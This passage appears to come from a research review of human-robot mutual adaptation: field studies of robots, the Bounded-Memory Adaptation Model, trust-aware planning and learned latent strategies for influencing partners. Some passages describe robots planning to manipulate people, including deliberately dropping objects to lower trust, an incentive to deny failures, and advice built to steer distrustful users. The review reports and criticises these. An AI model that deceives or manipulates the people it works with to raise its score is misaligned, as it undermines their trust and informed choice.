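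Waymo's fleet can't currently provide evidence about the commuter's motorway merge. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (November 2026) that California regulators had banned the cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company had then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

### Effects on how people treat each other

Gouy and colleagues (2014) put drivers in a simulator beside platoons whose vehicles kept very short gaps. Chen and colleagues report that the drivers followed the vehicle ahead more closely as a result. This effect on people driving in another lane would matter if automated platoons became common.

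It would be carry-over only if the drivers still followed closely on a later drive with no platoon in sight.

The autosteering experiment by Shirado and colleagues gives better evidence that an effect can persist without the machine, since pairs still seldom gave way after autosteering was switched off. But the machine was only an aid, so the change was in how people treated each other from the start. The experiment therefore shows that automation can damage cooperation between two people who both use it, but not that a driver who learns to block an automated car will start blocking human drivers.

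### Six months at home and three weeks in a café

The longest observations of people living with a robot come from homes. For *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. People's opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. De Graaf and colleagues attribute the recovery to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

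People's priorities also changed. Before they had the robot, they thought mainly about whether they could control it. Afterwards, its usefulness and attractiveness became important, as did enjoyment and the sense of a social presence. Those last two are also reasons why dependence on companion robots is an ethical concern.

The late rise could also be due to participants dropping out. Because the data are opinions, they don't show whether people spoke to the robot differently, gave it different tasks or worked around its failings.

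*RoboCafé in the Open*, by contrast, recorded what people did when a talking robot made coffee in a building at Johns Hopkins University. The study produced 12 days of usable data over three weeks. The robot took 148 orders from 108 customers, of whom 15 came back at least once. On first visits, 84 per cent of customers said something that the robot answered, compared with 50 per cent on return visits. The median number of remarks it answered fell from 6 to 0.5.

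This may be due to the novelty wearing off, to a change in the robot's behaviour, or to both. On some days the robot made small talk, and on others it kept to the order and answered only remarks that its software classified as relevant or addressed to it. All the usable data from the third week came from the second mode, because of faults on other days. Return visits tend to come late in a study, so the count could have fallen even if customers were talking as much as before. Three people also accounted for 22 of the 40 return visits.

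Individual customers give clearer examples of learning. One discovered the speaker's volume control while visiting with a group. On a later visit, this customer switched the sound off after ordering, and did so again the next day after telling the robot to stop talking. The software did not detect this and kept composing replies and logging them as spoken. Because the sound stayed off, the customer's new habit also changed the robot for the customers who followed.

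Another customer came on 12 days and typed a different string of gibberish as a name and email address each time. The robot identified people by their email address, so it always greeted this regular as a new customer. Overall, it failed to recognise returning customers on 24 of 40 visits. A robot has to be able to tell who people are before it can adapt to them over many encounters, and this raises questions of privacy and consent.

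### How far the evidence goes

| Claim | Controlled experiments | Roads, homes and public places |
|---|---|---|
| People change towards the robot | Strong | Suggestive |
| The change lasts | Limited | Weak |
| It spreads to dealings with others | Limited | Not shown |

The main evidence for the first claim is the one-lane bridge experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which people who met a submissive car came to behave differently from people who met a retaliating one. The study by Sagheb and colleagues also supports it, because drivers learned over 36 encounters to ignore the car's manoeuvres or anticipate them. Recordings from real roads show that people treat automated cars somewhat differently from human-driven ones, but the evidence that they learn to do so is only anecdotal.

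The best evidence of lasting change is the improvement in autistic children's joint attention a month after they watched robots perform plays. The autosteering effect lasted five rounds of a game. The home study ran much longer than the other two studies, but it tracked opinions.

The same children provide the best evidence for the third claim, because a human examiner tested them. But their robots were meant to teach a skill that the children would use with people, whereas a self-driving car merging into traffic has no such purpose. Nobody has yet measured whether drivers who learn to block these cars also become less willing to let human drivers in.

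## Modelling how willing a person is to switch

When a robot and a person start a job in different ways, the robot can carry on so that she might follow, or it can do the job her way. The better choice depends on how willing she is to switch, which is unknown when they first meet. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to estimate this during the job in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*. The approach began with their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model (BAM), which Kumar and colleagues still name in their review as a model that guides mutual adaptation.

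### Modes, memory and adaptability

The standard example is a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table clockwise, which leaves the robot facing the door, or anticlockwise, which leaves it facing into the room. Clockwise is better because the robot's forward sensor can then detect the door. A newcomer doesn't know this and may prefer anticlockwise. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

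The BAM describes the person like this:

1. There is a fixed set of modes, each a complete way of doing the job. Here there are two, clockwise and anticlockwise.
2. At each step, the person is in one mode and judges the robot's mode from the last k steps. She ignores everything earlier. If the robot has been inconsistent, she goes by the mode it used most often in that window.
3. If the robot's mode differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α and keeps her own with probability 1 − α.
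4. A small leftover probability covers anything else she might do, and the robot learns nothing about α from such a step.

The number α is her adaptability. Someone with α = 1 follows the robot at once, and someone with α = 0 never does.

The limited memory comes from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Limiting memory also keeps the planning manageable. With two modes, the record of what both partners did over k steps can take 2²ᵏ forms, which is 4 for k = 1, 64 for k = 3 and more than a million for k = 10.

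A designer can write the modes by hand, extract them from recorded demonstrations, predict them from the goals people might have, or take them from the equilibria of a game. The robot also needs a score for each way of finishing the job, which the model takes as given.

The robot plans with an MOMDP, in which it can see the table's angle and both partners' recent modes but has to infer α. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis and colleagues limited α to five values from 0 to 1, which gave 3,670 states. A solver computes an approximately optimal policy in advance. During the task, the robot looks up the best action for its current belief about α, sees what the person does, and updates the belief. The robot can therefore insist with one person and comply with another while following the same policy.

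### When to stop insisting

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on α being 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The first clash reveals nothing about α, because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot is doing. If she has seen it and still keeps to her own way, that is a refusal, and a person with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α. The robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

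| α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The mean is the probability that she will switch at the next attempt. Now suppose the better goal pays 10 points, the worse one pays 6, and each failed attempt costs 1. Complying is worth 6. If the mean is m, insisting once more and then complying if she refuses is worth

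10m + (6 − 1)(1 − m) = 5 + 5m

This exceeds 6 only when m is above 0.2. After one refusal, insisting is worth 6.25, so the robot insists. After two, it is worth 5.83, so the robot complies. Planning further ahead doesn't change these choices, because each refusal lowers m and so can't bring it back above 0.2.

If people's values of α follow the starting odds, this rule gets 62.5 per cent of them to the better goal and scores 7.6 points on average, compared with 6 for a robot that complies from the start. It also gives up on some people too early. After two refusals there is still a 47 per cent chance that α is above zero, so nearly half of the people the robot gives way to would have switched eventually.

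The rule depends heavily on the points. If the better goal were worth 30 points, the robot would insist until the seventh refusal. Nikolaidis explains in his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, that a robot will ignore the person altogether if its preferred goal is worth far more than the other and the penalty for disagreement is small. If the penalty is very large, the robot will always give in. The designer controls how stubborn the robot is by setting these values.

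### The table experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who pressed buttons to turn the table and watched a video of the result. The table started slightly anticlockwise so that the worse goal looked closer. The researchers excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's goal, because they wanted to see whether people would change their minds.

One group worked with a robot that used the BAM, and another with a fixed robot that always turned the table clockwise. The third group cross-trained with the robot, swapping roles so the robot could learn their preference. By the last trial, 57 per cent of the BAM group had switched to the robot's way of turning the table, compared with 26 per cent of the cross-trained group.

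The reported test covers 46 people, so these percentages correspond to 13 of 23 and 6 of 23. The difference is significant by the test the researchers used (p = 0.036), but a more cautious exact test gives p of about 0.07. In three later samples with the same table, the BAM robot persuaded between 47 and 60 per cent of people, which is fairly consistent with the original 57 per cent.

Everyone who worked with the fixed robot reached the better goal, because they couldn't finish any other way. But they rated it less trustworthy than the BAM group rated its robot (p = 0.048), and a fifth of them criticised it, for example as "poorly designed". In the BAM group, 26 per cent commented that the robot had adapted to them or tried to anticipate their moves. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the work. Trust ratings for the BAM robot were not more than half a point below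 those for cross-training on a five-point scale.

The experiment used a memory of three steps because, in a pilot with a memory of one step (k = 1), the person and the robot kept switching modes at the same moment in 23 per cent of the 30 cases. Suppose the person insists on her own mode, and the robot adopts it just as she switches to the robot's. She then goes back to her original mode. With a memory of one step, the robot's record shows only that she moved to the mode it had just been using, so it infers that she is adaptable. It stops giving way and waits for her to follow, while she continues in the mode she wanted all along. With three steps, the record still shows that she insisted at first, and the robot correctly infers that she is stubborn.

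### What people learn from a robot that gives way

In the experiment, the robot worked well with people who refused to switch, because it did the job their way. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected these people to trust the robot more as a result, and so be readier to follow it next time. A new study with 43 people gave some support for this. People who trusted the robot more at the outset were more likely to adapt to it, as were those who were less confident of their own ability.

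Each person carried the table four times. After the second time, the researchers reset the robot's belief about α to even odds, so that it tried to lead everyone again. The people who had insisted on their own way trusted the robot more by then, but only 13 per cent of them switched (3 of 23, going by the reported percentages). All 20 who had already adapted stayed with the robot's way.

The researchers attribute this to confidence. The insisters had finished the job in their own way, expected to be able to do so again, and rated their ability higher than before. When the robot gave way, it therefore raised both their trust, which makes switching more likely, and their confidence, which makes it less likely.

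A further experiment used a different task, in which a person and a robot met head-on in a hallway and had to pass on opposite sides. The robot always started on the side the person wanted. Among 65 people who did only this task, 48 per cent moved over. Another 58 people carried the table twice and then did the hallway task. Of those who had insisted at the table, 79 per cent insisted again in the hallway, while only 50 per cent of those who had adapted at the table adapted again.

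If α were a fixed trait, people who had adapted at the table should have been more willing to move over than newcomers, and people who had not adapted should have been less willing. Among newcomers, 48 per cent were willing. The figure was lower, at 21 per cent, for people who had not adapted at the table, but those who had adapted were hardly more willing than newcomers.

The participants' comments suggest why. One person who stayed put in the hallway had learned at the table that "HERB would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction". People who had insisted at the table had seen the robot give way, but those who had adapted had not, so they had no new reason to hold out or to move in the hallway.

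The statistics reported for the experiment imply that 24 people had insisted and 34 had adapted. That means 22 of the 58 (38 per cent) moved over in the hallway, compared with 48 per cent of the newcomers. We would expect a lower figure if the table task had taught some people to stand firm. But the two samples were recruited separately and a gap of this size could easily be chance, so the comments are better evidence for that explanation.

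A person's willingness to switch also depends on the task. Among the people who had adapted at the table but not in the hallway, 29 per cent said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right. So α depends partly on a person's disposition, but also on what she believes about the robot and what she thinks is proper in the situation. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe that the robot will adapt, but they left this for later work to test.

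The BAM can't represent that. The person in the model remembers three steps, so by the time she reaches the hallway she has forgotten the table. Her α also stays the same. In this sense the BAM is a static human model, because the robot learns which rule a person follows but assumes that the rule doesn't change.

In the worked example, the robot complies after two refusals, so a person can learn that two failed attempts will get her her own way. If she thinks that is worthwhile, she should refuse twice every time. The robot will then estimate a low α and predict her behaviour correctly, but for the wrong reason, since she might have followed readily if she had believed that the robot would hold out. The commuter is in the same position if the automated car drops back whenever she has closed the gap on it twice.

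This makes it hard to decide what the robot should remember between encounters. If it starts afresh with people who refused twice the first time, it will insist twice more and score about 5.5 points on average, even if their α hasn't changed. If they have learned always to refuse, it will score 4. A robot that remembers them and complies immediately will score 6, but it will stop finding out whether they have changed their minds, because it never again shows them the other way.

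### Sharing control of an arm

When a person and a robot move a table together, the robot has a practical reason to comply, because the table doesn't move while they disagree. That reason disappears when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and software adjusts her commands. Only the arm moves anything, so software that maximized its task score would ignore her. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for every step on which the arm appears to be heading for a different goal from hers.

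The robot also cannot observe her goal directly. Pushing the joystick forward might mean she wants the bottle on the left or the one on the right, and people sometimes push the wrong way. The robot therefore keeps a joint belief over her goal and her α. It also estimates which goal she thinks the arm is heading for, because she can only switch to a goal she has recognized.

In the experiment, 51 people used a real robot arm to clear two bottles off a table, three times each. They said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers made the other one the better goal. With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the other bottle in the last trial. With a robot that simply followed them, 2 of 17 switched goals at any point. Because so few people switched without pressure from the robot, this comparison shows more clearly than the table experiment that the robot caused the switching.

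However, 12 of the 16 chose the robot's bottle in at least one trial, so three of them had returned to their own choice by the end. That is too few people to show that they had learned to stick with their own choice, but it is a reason to run more than three trials.

People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for its own goal (p = 0.010), and their trust did not differ significantly from that of people whose robot just followed them. A difference in instructions weakens the first comparison. The researchers told the adaptive and follower groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands. By their account, they did not tell the group whose robot always went for its own goal, which was most likely to be annoyed by disobedience.

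The penalty also has to fall within a narrow range. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three steps cancelled out the gain. When Nikolaidis varied the penalty in simulations for his thesis, any smaller value made the robot ignore the person completely, and at 0.45 or more it nearly always did what she wanted. Only penalties between those two figures produced behaviour that could be called mutual adaptation. He suggests varying the penalty over the course of the task, or having the robot estimate the person's trust directly instead of using the penalty as a stand-in for it.

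Even a completely stubborn simulated user didn't always get the bottle she wanted. If she began by pushing straight forward, the robot could still take the other bottle because the arm was already so close to it by the time the robot worked out which one she wanted.

### Who decides which goal is better

In all these studies, the robot has information about which goal is better and the person doesn't. In the table study, one goal is better because the sensor has to face the door. In the hallway and bottle experiments, the researchers labelled as "better" whichever goal would put the robot in conflict with the person. Neither bottle was heavier or harder to grip than the other. The results therefore show how often people yield to a robot that pushes back, but not whether teams do better work, because the score improves automatically once people yield.

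A real robot may be wrong about which goal is better, and then the same policy would lead people away from the better one. The people who adapted most readily to HERB were those who trusted it and doubted themselves, so they would be the most likely to follow it to the worse goal. A confident person would resist, and the robot would then go along with that person's choice.

Mistakes in the table and hallway experiments also had little consequence for the participants. These were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who earned between 50 cents and 1.30 dollars and had no weight to hold and nobody to bump into. Reassuringly, the real arm persuaded 56 per cent of people, about the same share as HERB did on video (57 per cent). But nobody in that experiment was in a hurry or at risk either, whereas a driver at a motorway junction would be.

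The model also covers only one kind of adaptation, copying the robot's mode. People may instead do something different to make up for what the robot can't do.

### Telling people what to do

The robots described so far try to persuade people only through movement. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave HERB two kinds of sentence to use in the table task, a command ("Let's rotate the table clockwise") and a claim about itself ("I think I know the best way of doing the task").

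To plan with commands, the robot needs a second hidden number, c, the probability that a person obeys a command. The researchers kept c separate from α because people may respond differently to speech and to movement. They estimated both from an earlier group of participants, dividing the number of times a person switched by the number of times she and the robot had disagreed to get α, and by the number of commands she had heard to get c. Most people obeyed the first command, so the robot started with a higher estimate for c than for α.

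In the model, the claim may make a person more willing to follow the robot, but it doesn't specify which way to turn the table. The researchers measured this effect by comparing people's α before and after they heard the claim. Those who started at 0.5 or above became fully adaptable, while some of the more stubborn people didn't change.

In each version, the robot spoke only when its plan called for it. It might start turning the table, meet resistance, give a command, and comply if the person still refused. A total of 151 people took part:

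| What the robot could do | Share who switched to its way |
|---|---|
| Only turn the table | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way" | 79% |
| Also give commands | 100% |

Commands did significantly better than either alternative. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 50 people, so commands could have achieved a perfect score even with a true success rate of 94 per cent. The difference between the two alternatives, at 60 and 79 per cent, was not significant.

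The researchers wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, so they had it say "I know the best way of doing the task" to another 52 people. This time 90 per cent switched, again not significantly more than 79 per cent. Many people didn't believe either version, and one thought HERB might have been "programmed to oppose me".

Trust in the commanding robot was equivalent to trust in the silent one. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the robot that claimed to know best, and they conclude that it failed to retain people's trust. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent does not show that one is lower. However, the comments suggest that the robot's claim to know best put some people off.

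Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that people could not check whether the robot knew best. They contrast this with earlier work in which a car announced that it was braking for an obstacle the driver could see. They suggest that HERB might do better to explain that its camera can't see the door.

Commands work well, but factories are often too noisy for speech, and people can coordinate without it, as they do when crossing a busy street. Nikolaidis adds in his thesis that speech can lead people to expect too much of a robot's physical abilities, and so to lose trust when it fails. It is also unclear how long people would keep obeying, since the participants worked with HERB only briefly. The commands had no visible benefit, and a person who hears the same instruction every morning without ever seeing its purpose may well start to ignore it. The model with commands keeps both c and α fixed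 during the task, and the researchers say that repeated tasks would need a model in which people learn.

### Willingness that changes during the job

More recent systems allow for a person's willingness to change. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that asks people for help with particular steps of a job and keeps a running estimate of how likely they are to agree. In one episode, a person turned down two requests in a row and the estimate fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8.

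This explanation gave a specific reason why the robot needed the person, which HERB never did. A single episode can't show that the explanation persuaded the person, since the later requests may have been more reasonable. It does show an advantage of an estimate that can recover quickly. If the robot had treated this person as unwilling after two refusals, it would have been left with a step it couldn't do.

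Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, assume that people become less willing the longer a robot leads them the wrong way. A person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and the person's stubbornness s grows as

s = s₀ · e^(g/η)

Here s₀ is her stubbornness at the start, g is the discomfort that has built up while the team headed away from the route she probably prefers, and η is her tolerance. Once s exceeds 1, the robot follows her for the rest of the job. If she starts at 0.5, s reaches 1 when g is about 0.7η, and tripling her tolerance triples the discomfort needed to get there.

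This reverses the effect of persistence in the BAM. With a constant α above zero, she is just as likely to switch at the tenth attempt as at the first, so a robot that could wait long enough would eventually get her to switch. If she grows more stubborn, the robot has only a limited time to lead.

To estimate η, Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following it. They simulated the rest of the study, so no person carried anything. In one environment, the robot's own measure of a trip's distance and collision risk fell from an average of 2,280 when the robot followed the person throughout to 1,767 when it led a person of medium tolerance. Because the measure was the robot's own, letting the robot lead was bound to look good.

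The simulation also shows that a robot can change someone's choice without changing her mind about the original options. By the time the person of medium tolerance took over, the team had moved so far along the robot's route that it had become the better one for her as well, so she ended up where the robot had been heading. This model, too, leaves out what she may have learned from one job, because it resets her stubbornness to s₀ for the next.

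## Modelling people who learn what the robot can do and wants

Someone who has watched a robot knock a bin off a table will probably move the bin before the robot reaches past it again. She has learned what the robot can't do and worked out her own response, whereas the person in the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model copies the robot. Several models describe this sort of learning, and they differ mainly in how much the designer specifies by hand and how much must be learned from data.

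### Failing early to teach a lesson

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) presents the model that needs the least data. A person and a robot repeat a job for a fixed number of rounds and share the score. A table gives the score for each pair of robot and human actions. The robot has the correct table, while the person starts with a mistaken one. In each round the robot acts first, and the person responds with the action she believes is best.

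The hidden variable is the set of rows she has learned, where a row holds the scores for one robot action. Each time the robot takes an action, she learns that action's row with probability q. (The paper calls this probability α, but it measures learning, not willingness to switch.) She never forgets a row and learns nothing about actions she hasn't seen.

An invented example with two rounds shows when a robot can score higher by failing on purpose. In each round, a safe action earns 3 points. A harder action earns 10 if the person has prepared for it and 0 if she hasn't, and she will only learn to prepare by seeing the robot fail. Playing safe twice earns 6 points. Failing first and then trying the harder action again earns 10q on average, where q is the probability that she prepares after seeing the failure. Failing first is therefore better when q is above 0.6. It averages 8 points when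 q is 0.8 but only 5 when q is 0.5.

The robot can do better if it finds out between rounds whether she has learned, because it can go back to the safe action if she hasn't. Failing first is now worth 10q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 6 when q is above about 0.43. Failing in the last round never helps, because there is no later round to improve.

In the experiment, people put two cups in a bin while a robot arm fetched up to two bottles. The robot could knock a bin off the table, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle unless the person emptied it first. The score was the number of objects that ended up in the bins:

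| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed that people would begin by clearing only the cups, and they set q at 0.9. Over two rounds, idling would earn 4 points and trying for both bottles 3.6, so the robot should not fail on purpose. The 60 participants played three rounds, over which idling would earn 6 points and trying for both bottles 7.56, so the robot went for both bottles from the start.

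Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this with a robot whose model had people learning the whole table from a single lesson. That robot went for the nearer bottle first, because 1 point is better than 0, and then tried for both. But people can't learn about a heavy bottle from seeing a bin fall, and six out of ten participants failed to empty it in the second round. The robot whose model had people learning one row at a time scored 42 per cent more. The gap was 52 per cent when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and entered the answer into the program.

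People learned less reliably than the model assumed: 73 per cent of them emptied the bottle in the second round, compared with the 90 per cent assumed. Three of the eleven people had already emptied it in the first round, before the robot had failed at anything. If the 73 per cent includes those three, only five of the other eight learned to do so after the failure. The experimenter also told people that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits, so they weren't learning from the failure alone. A robot that can speak could instead ask people to empty the bottle.

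If the robot can't see what she has learned, the number of states it must consider grows quickly. Each row may be untried, tried, or definitely learned, so ten robot actions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states. The problem is easy if the robot can see what she has learned. The researchers prove that once a robot following the best policy has taught her a row, it stays with that row until the end. If a better row were worth teaching now, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained.

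The model's only inputs are a score table and one estimate of q, but it works only if both partners want the same thing. A commuter who fully understands what an automated car gains by merging, for example, still has no reason to help it.

### Trust as a summary of experience

People also generalise from what they have seen. Someone who has watched a robot carry three plastic bottles safely may let it carry a wine glass without having seen it carry one. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) represents a person's whole experience of the robot by one hidden number, their trust in it on a scale from 1 to 7.

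The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick the object up herself, which scores nothing. If the robot succeeds, it earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points for dropping the can and 9 for breaking the glass, but nothing for dropping a bottle.

Trust changes after each object according to

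new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

where a and b depend on what just happened, such as the robot lifting a bottle or dropping the glass. The researchers estimated these numbers from 222 people who did the task online and answered four questions about trust after every object. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, and people who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed.

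Her trust determines p, the probability she gives to the robot succeeding. She then lets it continue with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v = p × (points for success) + (1 − p) × (points for failure)

If she thinks the robot has an even chance of succeeding, v is 0.5 for a bottle and −3 for the glass. She would leave the bottle to the robot 62 per cent of the time and the glass only 5 per cent. Once she thinks it succeeds nine times in ten, she would leave the glass to it 86 per cent of the time. The robot's planner therefore begins with the bottles and saves the glass for last.

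In tests with 201 people online and 20 in person, this robot scored significantly higher than one that ignored trust and started with the glass. People stepped in to take the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often with the real arm. Average trust changed in a similar way in both groups, so the gain came from attempting the glass after people had seen the robot succeed.

This doesn't show that the robot has to estimate trust, because the study didn't test a robot that always took the bottles first, which might have scored as well. The data also only modestly support the trust model. Its log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts people's choices, was about 3 units higher than that of a model without trust. But the trust model has at least three more adjustable parameters, and a standard penalty for those would put the two roughly level.

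In these tests the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times in ten, so trusting it too much was dangerous. It reached for the can first to find out how much the simulated person trusted it. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that she would step in when it came to the glass. It scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to keep trust as high as possible.

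Deliberately dropping bottles is a strange way to behave for a small gain, and the gain depends on the set-up. The researchers had cut the reward for lifting a bottle to 0.3 points, so the robot lost little by dropping one. The robot also couldn't speak, and it had to try to lift the glass at some point unless the person took it. A robot that could leave the glass alone or warn the person wouldn't need to drop anything. Nobody has tested the deliberate failures on people in this task.

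Newer work also models the effect of what the robot says. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether to let a delivery robot drive itself or steer it by hand while they did a second task. Their model infers trust from those decisions, and its estimates matched the trust people reported. After a failure, trust recovered most when the robot gave a long explanation and fell least when it denied the failure.

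The result about denial should worry a designer, because a robot that plans to keep trust high would have a reason to deny its mistakes. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a related problem in earlier work on robots that give advice. It reports that one model assumed people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, and that planning with models of this kind can produce manipulative behaviour. Presumably the robot could recommend the wrong option so that the person picks the right one. A robot that plans with a trust model therefore needs a separate rule against deception.

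A single number also can't represent someone who, for good reason, trusts the robot with bottles but not with glass. Not all recent models include changes in trust. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which plans how an automated vehicle can signal to drivers, keeps their trust fixed and tests the method only in simulation.

### Learning how people learn

The models so far fix in advance how experience changes a person. Tian and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn this from recordings of beginners. The hidden variable θ is the person's internal model. It might contain her idea of how heavily a robot arm responds to her commands, or the goal she wants to reach. The network predicts her next θ from what has happened so far.

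The recordings don't contain θ, so the researchers had to infer it from her commands. They assume her commands are roughly the best ones given what she currently believes. If she steers as though the arm moved straight when it actually drifts to one side, she probably doesn't know about the drift. Training adjusts the network until the beliefs it predicts make her recorded commands as likely as possible. To make this practical, the researchers treat the arm's motion as linear and her costs as quadratic, which gives a formula for her best command at every moment.

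Once the robot can predict how its user learns, it can choose experiences that teach her faster, for example by exaggerating the drift in its arm. Say the arm drifts 15 millimetres with each movement, she expects no drift, and she corrects her expectation by a fifth of the error each time. After three ordinary movements, she expects about 7 millimetres. If the robot doubles the drift to 30, she expects almost 15 after three movements, and the robot can stop exaggerating.

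The network models an average learner, so it can give an unusually quick learner a false expectation. In the same example, someone who corrects half her error each time would expect 26 millimetres after the three exaggerated movements, which is further from the truth than what someone who had practised normally would expect.

Tian and colleagues recorded 12 people learning to steer a real arm with hand gestures, then tested the teaching robot on 10 others. The arm combined each person's command with its own in equal parts. Its paths show that it exaggerated the drift at the start. People's commands were closer to the ideal with the teaching robot than when they practised unaided (p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they had learned more or understood the arm better. Because the robot shared control throughout the teaching condition, the study doesn't show how well the people it taught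 would have steered alone.

In simulation, the method could also change what people wanted. A simulated person was steering an object to one of three trays without noticing that only one had space. The robot was rewarded for getting the object to the right tray with little intervention, and nobody had told it to change her mind. But its model predicted that she could learn, so it pushed hard early on and then eased off. A robot with a static human model pushed too weakly, kept losing reward while they disagreed, and ended up carrying out her commands.

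The method needs a lot of data and can mistake one human limitation for another. A person who only plans a moment ahead may steer badly even though she understands the arm perfectly. The network would attribute her steering to a false belief, and the robot would try to correct a belief she doesn't hold. The model also assumes that people react to where things are without considering what the robot might do next. That may be true of a beginner with a joystick, but the commuter speeds up because she expects the automated car to merge.

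### Learning strategies from scratch

A robot can also learn what kind of partner it has without anyone specifying what to look for. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the latent strategy z is a list of eight numbers with no assigned meaning. One neural network, the encoder, takes the states, actions and rewards of the last encounter and outputs z for the next. A second network, the decoder, uses z to predict what the robot will experience in that encounter. Training both on pairs of consecutive encounters forces z to capture whatever about the partner affects the robot's experience.

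The robot then learns a policy that takes z into account and maximizes reward over many encounters. If its actions in one encounter affect which z it meets in the next, it can learn to bring about the strategies that earn it more reward. This method is called LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent.

In a test of LILI, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. The blocker stopped 91 per cent of the last 100 shots with LILI and 44 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left, and it learned to position itself so that the striker aimed left 41 per cent of the time, instead of about a third.

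The full version, which also tried to influence the opponent's strategy, was too brittle to use against a person. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when human shots were slightly off. The researchers instead used a version that only predicted the opponent's next strategy. It stopped 29 of 40 shots from one expert player, compared with 18 of 40 for ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that the robot could anticipate a person who followed the same rule as the robot striker, but not that it could influence people.

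LILI also performs worse when partners remember more encounters. Xie and colleagues tested this in a simulated chase, where the other player moved according to where the robot had ended up in most of the last N encounters. The robot's average reward fell from −0.72 when N was 1 to −1.74 when it was 5 and −4.49 when it was 11, close to the −5.16 of a robot that didn't model the other player. They expect people to have short memories, but a habit that forms over thirty mornings may depend on many of those mornings.

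The method also assumes that everyone changes strategy by the same rule. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, add a second hidden variable for the rule, which their robot infers from the last few values of z. Of three people building towers beside a robot, one might copy its last choice of block, another might avoid that block, and the third might ignore the robot. The second variable lets the robot tell these people apart and notice when one of them switches to a different rule. Parekh and Losey call this version RILI, for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent.

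In the first experiment, 22 people played tag on a screen against a program that started with no knowledge of the game. Over 15,000 rounds, or about 680 per person, RILI caught people 37 per cent more often than LILI. Towards the end, people playing against RILI also hid more often in the half of the circle nearer its starting point, which is some evidence that it influenced them. But each method was trained only once, in a long run that continued from player to player, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

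In the second study, a real robot arm tried to choose the same coloured block as the person. It had trained on 10,000 encounters with simulated partners before having 30 with each person. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of 11 people. LILI chose the middle block 87 per cent of the time, because the middle is never far from the right answer.

The reported Z of −3.93 is further from zero than this test can give with 11 people, so the researchers must have counted something other than people. A result of ten out of 11 people would still be unlikely by chance (p of about 0.01). A bigger limitation is that Parekh and Losey asked people to choose a pattern and stick to it, so the study tested how quickly the robot recognised a person's rule, not whether it could follow someone whose rule was changing.

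Training on simulated partners helps only if real people resemble them. When the researchers gave a trained RILI program simulated partners that followed rules suggested by members of the public, its performance dropped and took hundreds of the run's 1,000 encounters to recover. The commuter, who meets the automated car once each working day, would take about four years to reach 1,000 encounters. A fleet could pool what its cars learn from different drivers, but it would then need a way to determine which lessons apply to her.

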